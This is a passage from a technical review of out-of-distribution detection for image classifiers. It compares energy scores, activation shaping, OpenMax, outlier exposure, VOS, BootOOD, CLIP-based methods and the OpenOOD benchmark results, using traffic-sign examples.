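| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
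| Softmax with T = 1,000, no nudge | 0.3343 | 0.3343 | 0.3346 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Negative energy | 5.02 | 10.02 | 5.02 |

Liu and colleagues also explain why softmax loses the information. The log of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so these differences partly cancel. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

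Across six datasets of unfamiliar images, switching from softmax to energy scores reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose by only one point on average, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and fell on textures and house numbers.

The theoretical case for energy is weaker than it looks. If the density of images had the form p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z (with T = 1), with the same constant Z for every image, then

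−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z,

and ranking images by energy would rank them by density. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the same derivation. But ordinary training gives no reason to expect that form. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes none of its probabilities, so it doesn't change the training loss either. One network could give a photograph the logits (5, 1, 0) and another (10, 6, 5), and the two would be equally good classifiers with very different energies. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images by raising the logit of the right class, which seems to be what usually happens, but nothing in the loss requires it. Energy is useful because familiar images do tend to get large logits, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. And even a perfect density would not settle which images are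 novel, as the experiments with generative models showed.

The lower logits and their order can help too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the largest logit with some of the next largest, choosing how many for each network, and reports an FPR95 on ImageNet 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that each known class tends to have its own typical order of the other classes' logits. For dog photographs, "cat" might usually rank second and "truck" last, so an image classified as a dog with "truck" in second place would be suspicious, however high its top logit.

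### Clipping and rescaling the features

Activation-shaping methods change the penultimate-layer features before the network turns them into logits, then usually compute the energy from those logits. They exploit the fact that unfamiliar images often activate a few features very strongly, while familiar images spread their activity over more features.

The earliest of the three best-known methods is *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which replaces each feature h with min(h, c), where the cap c is, for example, the value that 90% of the training features stay below. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH. In its main version, the monitor adds up an image's features to get s₁, sets a fixed percentage of the smallest to zero, adds up the rest to get s₂, and multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂). *Scaling for Training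 Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that removing features made ASH worse and that its benefit came from the rescaling. The paper introduced SCALE, which multiplies all the features by the same factor and sets none of them to zero.

A small example illustrates all three. Suppose the logit of the predicted class is the sum of four features, and the other logits are too low to matter. A familiar image has the features (2, 2, 1.5, 1) and an unfamiliar one has (6, 0.5, 0, 0), so both have a logit of 6.5.

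| Method | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shaping | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| ReAct, cap of 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| ASH, keeping the largest two | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| SCALE, same factor | 33.0 | 17.7 |

In the familiar image, the two largest features make up 4 of the 6.5 points, so the factor is exp(6.5/4), or about 5.1. In the unfamiliar image, they make up the whole total, so the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7. ASH then loses part of this advantage by deleting two useful features of the familiar image. Each method needs its own threshold because their scores are on different scales. The classifier can still classify images using the unaltered features, so its accuracy stays the same.

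None of this helps if an unfamiliar image produces activations that are spread like those of a familiar one, which is most likely when the novel class resembles a known class. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in large evaluations, post-hoc scores, including activation shaping, often stop improving on such images.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ordinary ReLU networks become more certain as their input moves further from anything they have seen. A ReLU sets negative sums to zero. A network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

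Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in one region for good, so every logit follows a straight line:

zₖ(αx) = vₖα + aₖ.

The class with the steepest line keeps increasing its lead over the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting image, as long as no two classes have identical weights in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition.

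For example, suppose a network's two logits are 0.2α + 2 for "stop" and 0.3α + 1 for "give way". At α = 1, the network assigns "stop" a probability of 71%. At α = 100, the input is unlike any sign, but the network assigns "give way" a probability of 99.99%.

The consequences differ from score to score.

- The maximum softmax probability approaches 1, so the input looks perfectly familiar.
- ODIN's temperature only delays this, because the average lead keeps growing. Hein and colleagues add that the nudge moves the input towards even higher confidence.
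- The maximum logit and the negative energy grow without limit if the steepest line rises, as it does here. If all the lines fall, say with slopes of −0.1 and −0.2, the softmax probability still approaches 1, but both of these scores drop and the monitor flags the input. They therefore avoid the problem in some directions and not in others.
- ReAct's cap keeps the features, and with them the logits, within fixed limits. The score can still be high enough to pass.
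- ASH and SCALE have no cap, so their scores can grow like the plain energy.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a network mistakes a tram warning for a stop sign, but it does show that confidence doesn't automatically fall with distance. They also show that networks built from functions that fade with distance from stored points avoid this problem, giving every class nearly the same probability far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a ReLU network an extra class designed to dominate the known classes at a great distance. Both remedies require changing the network, while the scores in this section don't.

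### OpenMax and open-set recognition

Novel classes are a more common worry than inputs of impossible brightness. Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "unknown". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, an early way to do this with a trained deep network by replacing softmax.

1. For each known class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
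2. Measure how far those images' logits lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of the highest-ranked classes. The fitted curves turn each distance into a weight wₖ, which is close to 0 for a typical member of the class and close to 1 for an image further away than nearly all of them. Classes lower in the ranking get smaller weights.
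4. Move that share of each logit to a new "unknown" class: the known classes keep (1 − wₖ)zₖ, and the unknown class gets Σ wₖzₖ.
5. Apply softmax to all N + 1 values. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is too low.

Suppose the correctly classified images of one class have average logits of (10, 6, 5). A new image with logits (5, 1, 0) is about 8.7 away from that average. If the fitted curve gives this class a weight of 0.8 and the other weights are zero, OpenMax moves 4 of the class's 5 points to "unknown". The known classes are left with logits of (1, 1, 0), and "unknown" has a logit of 4, which gives it a probability of 89%. Softmax on the original logits would give the top class 97.6%.

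OpenMax uses the absolute size of the logits, as the energy does, but compares them with what is normal for each class. It has more settings to choose, including how many extreme distances to fit and how many classes to adjust. It also behaves oddly when a logit is negative, because subtracting a fraction of a negative number raises it. If a novel image produces the same logits as a known class, OpenMax accepts it, as any other output score would.

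Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) questioned whether open-set recognition needs special methods. In *Open-Set Recognition*, they compared many networks and found that the more accurately a network classified the known classes, the better it detected novel ones. They then trained an ordinary classifier with better data augmentation and training schedules, and scored each image by its maximum logit. This approach matched or beat most of the specialised methods. A plausible reason is that a network needs finer features to tell similar classes apart, and those features also reveal more differences from a novel class.

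Later evidence supports the trend but shows that it weakens among more accurate networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares 54 ImageNet networks from nine families, using each network's softmax probability to detect outliers. For weak and medium networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, equally accurate networks varied much more in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Some of the best had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. Their AUROC jumped although their accuracy hardly changed, presumably because they had already seen the "novel" classes in training.

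Johnsen and Remonato found something similar in *SafetyCage*, which used distances between a network's hidden values to detect misclassified images of familiar classes. On a digit classifier with 98% accuracy, their detector caught 117 of 196 errors but also raised 526 false alarms. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 49% accuracy, it did no better than guessing. The two classifiers also worked on different images, so accuracy may not be the only cause, but a detector evidently has little information to use if the network hasn't learned to separate its own classes.

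High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a network's features will separate novel classes from known ones, particularly when it is trained on few classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, a novel class, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, which is another case of feature collapse.

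### Uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity

The same paper objects more generally that a softmax probability indicates which known class an image is likely to belong to, not whether it belongs to any of them. A low value means that the network cannot clearly distinguish between the known classes. If that is right, a better formula for combining the logits will not solve the problem, because for two kinds of image, the network's certainty about the class does not indicate whether the class is known.

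Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and more than one label is correct. The networks were noticeably less certain about these photographs than about others, even though the photographs came from the same collection as the training images. Output scores separated the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%.

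But some unfamiliar images get a confident answer. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet networks treated pictures of striped textures much like familiar photographs, and every output score tested did about as badly as guessing. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the softmax probability and more than 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy (a measure of how evenly softmax spreads the probability). On ImageNet-OOD, the largest network still accepted 56% of the unfamiliar images by its softmax probability, while a ResNet-50 accepted 77%.

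Combining output scores with feature distances helped some networks on textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. It cannot help after feature collapse, because the network computes the logits from the same features.

A common response is to instead measure uncertainty about the network's weights. Engineers can train several networks and see how much they disagree, or estimate a range of plausible weights for a single network. This uncertainty should be greater for inputs far from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that it would disappear with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, a detector of this kind got worse as the training set grew, until it was hardly better than a single ordinary network.

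The main reply is that uncertainty and unfamiliarity often occur together in practice. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, the logits of a novel object are usually lower and closer together, so it looks both unfamiliar and uncertain. That would explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline has, as the critics acknowledge, remained competitive on newer benchmarks.

The objection also applies more to some scores than to others. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) express the same uncertainty about the label, yet their maximum logits differ by five, and so do their energies. These two scores therefore measure something besides uncertainty among the known classes, although they still failed on the striped textures.

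How much the objection matters also depends on what the monitor is for. If it is meant to reject the classifier's errors, as Guérin and colleagues propose, it is often right to flag an ambiguous image from a known class, because the classifier is more likely to misclassify it. A confident answer about an image from a novel class is a failure whether the monitor is meant to detect errors or novel classes. This failure is most likely when the classifier was trained on few classes, or when the novel class shares the features that distinguish one known class from the others.

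## Training for detection and using large pretrained models

Ordinary training teaches a network to tell the known classes apart but teaches it nothing about unfamiliar images. A detector added afterwards can use only the features this training produced. Engineers who can retrain the network can instead make detection part of the training, or start from a much larger model pretrained on data that covers far more than their own classes.

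### Showing the network some outliers

The most direct approach is to show the network pictures of other things and train it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this by adding a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ × [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)].

Here x is a familiar image of class y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of known classes and λ is a weight, set to 0.5 for images. The term in brackets is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The tram warning from the beginning of this report got 92.6% for stop, 4.6% for give way and 2.8% for no entry, which makes the term 2.24. If each sign got a third, the term would be 1.10, so training pushes the network towards an even split.

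The researchers took outliers from large collections of web photographs. For small images, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 standard ones. They fine-tuned already trained classifiers for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then tested them on outlier collections not used in training. The table gives the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability.

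| Familiar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These gains are much larger than most changes of score achieve. But they depend on the assumption that whatever separates the known classes from the training outliers will also separate them from future outliers. The assumption held surprisingly well for the house-number classifier, which learned to detect emojis and street lettering after training with photographs of ordinary scenes as outliers. It failed when Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised what the noise looked like and got no better at detecting anything else.

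Training a traffic-sign classifier with a million web photographs as outlier examples would teach it to reject kitchens and cats, but would probably help it little in telling an unfamiliar 40 km/h sign from a familiar 60 km/h sign, since the two differ by only one digit. The engineers would also have to remove every picture of a known sign from the collection. Otherwise, they would be training the network to treat known signs as outliers.

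Accuracy can also fall. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of ImageNet's classes, the starting classifier was 86.4% accurate, while a network trained with MixOE, a variant that mixes outliers with familiar images, was 85.0% accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided a noticeable loss by considering accuracy when they chose λ.

### Inventing outliers among the features

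If suitable photographs are hard to find, the training can invent outliers. Generating whole images is difficult, so Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate feature vectors instead. Their method resembles the Mahalanobis detector but uses the fitted classes during training:

1. Keep a queue of recent penultimate-layer features for each class, and estimate the class averages μₖ and a shared covariance matrix Σ.
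2. Draw random vectors from the normal distribution with average μₖ and covariance Σ, and keep only those whose density is below a small value ε. These are the virtual outliers v.
3. Train the network to give familiar images x a low energy E and virtual outliers a high one, alongside its normal task.

The loss for the third step is

−log σ(φ(E(v))) − log σ(−φ(E(x))),

where φ is a small learned function and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The network can then use the same function to score new images.

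The virtual outliers lie closer to the familiar images than "low density" suggests. With 512 independent features, a typical member of a class lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the class average, and the most distant one in a thousand lies about 24.8 away, only 10% further. This closeness suits drawing a tight boundary around each class, but the outliers lie in random directions that have no particular connection with real novel objects.

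Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and label each one. This avoids the problem of a familiar sign and an unfamiliar one sharing a photograph. The familiar data came from PASCAL VOC, and the unfamiliar data were everyday photographs from MS-COCO. VOS lowered the FPR95 from 56.9% for the plain energy score to 47.5%, which means the network still accepted almost half of the unfamiliar objects. The AUROC rose from 83.7% to 88.7%, while using outliers from an image generator instead left the AUROC at 83.7%. Accuracy on the known objects stayed about the same. VOS needs no extra pictures, but it needs a new training run.

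BootOOD, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2025, puts its invented outliers between the known classes, where a novel class that resembles two of them might plausibly land. The network first trains until neural collapse has drawn each class towards its own point around a common centre. BootOOD then blends the features of two images from different classes:

h = w hᵢ + (1 − w) hⱼ,

with a random weight w between 0 and 1. A blend always lies closer to the centre than the classes themselves. If the class points are at distance m from the centre and there are C classes, the blend's squared distance is

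m² [1 − 2w(1 − w) × C/(C − 1)].

An equal blend lies at 50% of the normal distance with three classes, 67% with ten and 70% with a hundred. A temporary extra layer trains the network to keep the blends on several inner shells, and another loss discourages them from pointing towards any class. The finished classifier doesn't need the extra layer, so it runs at its normal speed.

On near-OOD images, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200. Wang and colleagues report that it beat every method that did not use real outliers, and on CIFAR-100 it also beat the methods that did. Classification accuracy improved or stayed within a fraction of a point of the original.

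The three results use three different scores. The length of the feature vector worked best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 43.1%, worse than guessing, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities worked best. Wang and colleagues say they chose the score using only familiar images, but they don't explain how they could tell from those images which score detects unfamiliar ones. The 43.1% is also hard to reconcile with their plot of CIFAR-100 features, which they describe as showing longer vectors for familiar images and only a narrow overlap.

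Neither method is sure to prevent feature collapse, and a tighter boundary around a class doesn't help if a novel image's features fall in the middle of that class.

### Contrastive training and ensembles

Self-supervised contrastive training teaches a network, without labels, to place two altered copies of the same photograph close together in feature space and far from other photographs. This should make the network keep details that a classifier can discard, because the label "stop sign" is not enough to tell one photograph of a stop sign from another.

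The evidence that contrastive training improves detection is mixed. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, the contrastive method CSI raised the AUROC on a driving dataset from 77.5% with the energy score to 84.1%, but lowered it on PASCAL VOC from 83.7% to 81.8%. In both cases the object detector became slightly less accurate at its main task. Contrastive training also tends to take a lot of computation, since each image needs at least two passes through the network and training often runs for hundreds of epochs.

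An ensemble can be used without changing the loss function. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the softmax probabilities. Suppose one network classifies a tram warning sign as a stop sign with 95% probability, and another classifies it as a give way sign with 94%. The highest average probability is then only about 50%, so the monitor flags the picture, although it would have accepted either network's prediction alone. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as using one.

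This works only if the networks give different answers. All five learn from the same pictures and labels, so they may all discard the same detail, such as the colour of a sign's rim, and give the same wrong answer.

### One architecture trained in 56 ways

Researchers usually compare detectors on one or two standard networks, so it is unclear how much of a result is due to the detector. To address this, Krumpl and colleagues in 2026 ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, which had learned from the same ImageNet photographs and differed only in how they were trained. Some were trained on distorted or blended images, some on adversarial images, some with contrastive training, and some with newer recipes designed for high accuracy. None had been trained for detection. The tests used eight collections of unfamiliar images, including handwritten digits and artificial test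 patterns.

More accurate networks were not reliably better at detection. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. However, most of the less accurate networks were trained on adversarial images, which may explain the correlation better than accuracy does. Above 76.2%, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.08. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, labelled 80.9% of familiar images correctly but was among the worst at detection, with an average AUROC of 74.3%. A network trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each picture, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 89.7%.

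Contrastive training gave no general advantage here either. Networks trained with SimCLRv2 and MoCo v3 averaged 88.0% and 85.6%, compared with 88.9% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy.

MixUp and CutMix, two popular training techniques, help explain the poor result for TorchVision 2, which uses both. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both improve accuracy, but they also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. The table shows the FPR95 for two detectors with unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

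| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct relies on unfamiliar images producing a few very strong features, but the newer training recipes change that pattern. An engineer who chose ReAct based on the first row and later switched to the more accurate TorchVision 2 network would get a worse detector than the maximum logit.

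The researchers also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the choice of detector alone for 7% and the choice of network alone for 10%. The combination of detector and network accounted for a further 21%, more than the two did separately. When the researchers left out the near-OOD images, which are hard for every detector, the combination's share rose to about a third.

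SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied greatly between networks. GRAM came second with 6.5, and its results varied much less. It measures how strongly the activation maps in each layer occur together and flags combinations outside the range seen in training. Krumpl and colleagues recommend GRAM, nearest neighbours or the relative Mahalanobis distance for networks trained with newer recipes. They tuned several detectors separately for each network using some unfamiliar images, so a user without such images may get worse results.

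The study also makes the difference between detecting novelty and detecting errors unusually clear.

| Comparison (AUROC) | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right against wrong answers, familiar images | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Familiar images labelled correctly against unfamiliar images | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Familiar images labelled wrongly against unfamiliar images | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

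GRAM can't detect when the classifier misreads a familiar sign, so it would be a poor choice on its own for a monitor meant to reject every wrong answer. However, it doesn't flag those misread signs as new, an error that is much more common with the softmax probability.

### Four objectives on a smaller network

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, kept the architecture fixed too, at the smaller ResNet-18, and changed the loss. They compared:

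- cross-entropy, the ordinary loss −log p_y;
- prototype loss, which pulls each image towards a learned central point for its class;
- triplet loss, which makes an image lie closer to one of its own class than to one of another class, by a fixed margin;
- average precision loss, which trains each class's score to rank members of the class above all other images.

They trained every network five times. The table gives the average AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images.

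| Objective | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |

With ten classes, the choice of loss hardly mattered. With 200, triplet loss scored nine points lower than cross-entropy on near-OOD images, and its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets become harder to find as the number of classes grows. They recommend cross-entropy as the default.

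The table cannot show which loss produces the best features, because the score changed along with the loss. The triplet network used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used softmax probabilities or their entropy. The cross-entropy network might have done better still with nearest-neighbour distances, but nobody measured them. Genç and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a comparison of combinations of loss and score.

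BootOOD's 84.2% on ImageNet-200 is only 0.6 points above the result for ordinary cross-entropy here, on the same architecture and benchmark. The differences are larger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at about four and two points. The two teams trained their networks separately, so small differences mean little.

Together, the two studies suggest finishing the classifier first, then testing several detectors on it to choose one. A published ranking of detectors on the original ResNet-50 is a reasonable guide only for networks trained in much the same way.

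### Transformers with more to draw on

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, instead of sliding filters across it. It turns each patch into a vector and updates every vector using information from all the others. This update, called attention, lets distant parts of the picture influence one another from the first layer.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that pretraining on a large image collection can improve detection. They took transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from about 85%, the previous best, to more than 96%. It reached 98.7% when they used one example image from each unfamiliar class.

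This result doesn't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. Krumpl and colleagues tested four transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet. They classified images more accurately than the ResNets but were no better at detection. Distance-based detectors and GRAM still worked fairly well on them, while activation shaping got much worse. Most of the advantage in the 2021 experiment therefore probably came from the extra data.

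### Comparing an image with words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign" and picks the closest. Engineers can define a new set of classes by typing their names.

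Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax to the similarities:

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class k, and T is a temperature. It requires no training on the known classes, but softmax again ignores the overall level of the similarities, so an image that fits every name poorly can still get a high score.

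NegLabel, from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), deals with this by adding thousands of words that have little to do with the known classes. In its basic form, the score is the known classes' share of the total:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(sₖ/T) / [Σ_known exp(sₖ/T) + Σ_unrelated exp(sⱼ/T)].

Suppose a picture of a tram has a similarity of 0.22 to the known class "stop sign" and 0.29 to the negative label "tram", and its similarity to every other word is too low to matter. At T = 0.01, the known classes get a share of only 0.1%. The negative labels act much like the "other" class that an ordinary classifier lacks, and NegLabel needs only words to add them because CLIP has already learned to match words with pictures.

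With ImageNet as the familiar data and four collections of nature photographs, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar data, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4% and an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 42.7% and 90.8% for MCM. These collections are mostly easy to tell from ImageNet by their content. Near-OOD images are harder for NegLabel because it uses words that are far from the known class names. For example, a list of words far from "60 km/h speed limit" is unlikely to include "40 km/h speed limit". The method also needs class names that appear in captions, and a hairline crack in a particular machine part may not have one.

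### Is the class still novel?

CLIP's training images almost certainly included trams, and ImageNet-21K includes the aeroplanes, cats and trucks that served as unfamiliar classes for CIFAR-100. The classifier has no labels for these classes, but the network was pretrained on images of them. In the earlier comparison of 54 ImageNet networks, detection also improved sharply for some networks whose pretraining had covered the "novel" classes.

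A pretrained network may recognise a tram warning sign as foreign because it has seen hundreds of them, rather than by general principles. For a car maker running a monitor, the detection is useful either way. The difference matters when someone uses the benchmark result to predict how the monitor will handle something truly new, such as a sign that a government introduces next year. No existing pretraining collection can contain that sign, so a score on trams and trucks is weak evidence that the monitor will detect it.

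Krumpl and colleagues excluded networks with other pretraining data for this reason. That is hardly possible for web-scale models, because few people can check 400 million captions for every test class. A stricter test would use things that did not exist when the training data was collected. Ren and colleagues ran a test of this kind on newly discovered bacteria, and their likelihood ratio did much worse on it than on pictures of clothing and digits.

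The same question applies to outlier exposure, though to a lesser extent, because removing duplicate images from the outlier collection still leaves other images of the same kinds of object.

### How much is convolution to blame?

A pixel-wise test computes its ECDFs directly from the images, so replacing the convolutional network with a transformer would do little to fix the test's problems. The architecture also does not change how many images a batch test needs when only 1% of them are novel.

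Feature collapse comes from training on a short list of labels. Training a network only to separate 43 traffic signs doesn't require its features to encode the colour of a sign's rim, whether the network is a transformer or convolutional. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, the best of the feature detectors compared earlier reached 79% with ResNet-50 and 82% with the transformer ViT-B/16. With ResNet-50, the average over all detectors and collections differed by 15 points between TorchVision 2 and AugMix training. The two comparisons use different test images, but they suggest that training matters more than whether the network uses convolution.

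Some difficulties depend on the architecture. Researchers developed activation shaping on convolutional networks, and it transfers badly to transformers. The proof that confidence grows far from the training data covers piecewise linear networks, which include most convolutional classifiers but not standard transformers. In one of the 56 ResNets, the spatial filters kept their random starting weights, and only the rest of the network learned. It classified 74.9% of familiar images correctly, but its average AUROC was 79.8%, about nine points below that of an ordinary network with nearly the same accuracy. This is only one network, but the result suggests that learned convolutional filters can help a detector.

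## How well detection works, and what an alarm is worth

A detection score depends on the familiar images, the unfamiliar images and the network, and for a long time researchers chose their own. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these choices in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, fixes the images and provides shared code, so different teams' results are at least roughly comparable.

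### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

The largest version of the test uses a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues take 50,000 photographs of the same classes that weren't used in training, with 45,000 serving as the familiar test images and 5,000 used to choose a detector's settings. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 photographs from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected photographs. The far-OOD images are nature photographs from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. The benchmark calculates AUROC for each collection and then averages within the near and far groups, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard though it is about an eighth the size.

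Many detectors have settings that must be chosen, such as the number of neighbours. OpenOOD v1.5 picks the values that give the best AUROC on 5,000 familiar and 1,763 unfamiliar photographs kept out of the test. It also uses different classes for the validation, training and test outliers. In the first version, some classes appeared in both the training and test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification of classes the network had already seen.

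Shin and Kim ran 18 detectors on this benchmark in 2026. The table gives the AUROC of five of them on three networks trained on ImageNet. Swin-T is a transformer that compares patches mainly within small windows.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 86.3% |
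| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 62.4% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| ASH (activation shaping) | 78.2% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 92.7% | 75.2% | 91.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 89.2% |

Every detector did 8 to 22 points better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, except ASH on the two transformers, where it performed close to chance. None of the 18 detectors exceeded 80.1% on near-OOD images with any of these networks. Adding Shin and Kim's signal, PLUS, raised the best result to 81.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured 82.2% in 2023 for ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, so these comparisons show little progress on near-OOD images in three years.

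Small differences in such tables mean little. For nearest neighbours on ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report 71.1% on near-OOD images, compared with 68.6% here. Both results use the same benchmark and type of network, so a different setting alone may explain a gap of two or three points.

Scores fall much further when the familiar images vary more. Zhang and colleagues added distorted images, images in other artistic styles and newly collected photographs, all showing known classes that the detector should accept. Most detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. The score for the softmax probability detector fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images.

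The classifier's accuracy on the familiar images fell too, from 76.2% to 54.4%. It misclassified almost half of them, so many flags on these images would have been correct for a monitor meant to catch errors.

### Why the rankings change

Zhang and colleagues found that nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method they tested on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, while ASH reached 75.3%. On ImageNet, ASH scored 78.2% and nearest neighbours 71.1%. They suspect this reversal is partly because each team refines its method on its own choice of datasets, and the method may not transfer to others.

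The detectors also make different assumptions. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis distance works well only if the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cluster and the clusters have similar shapes. ASH assumes that familiar images produce activity spread over many features. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the classes and the training. For example, training with RegMixup, which adds blended images, raised the near-OOD score of the softmax probability on ImageNet-200 from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%.

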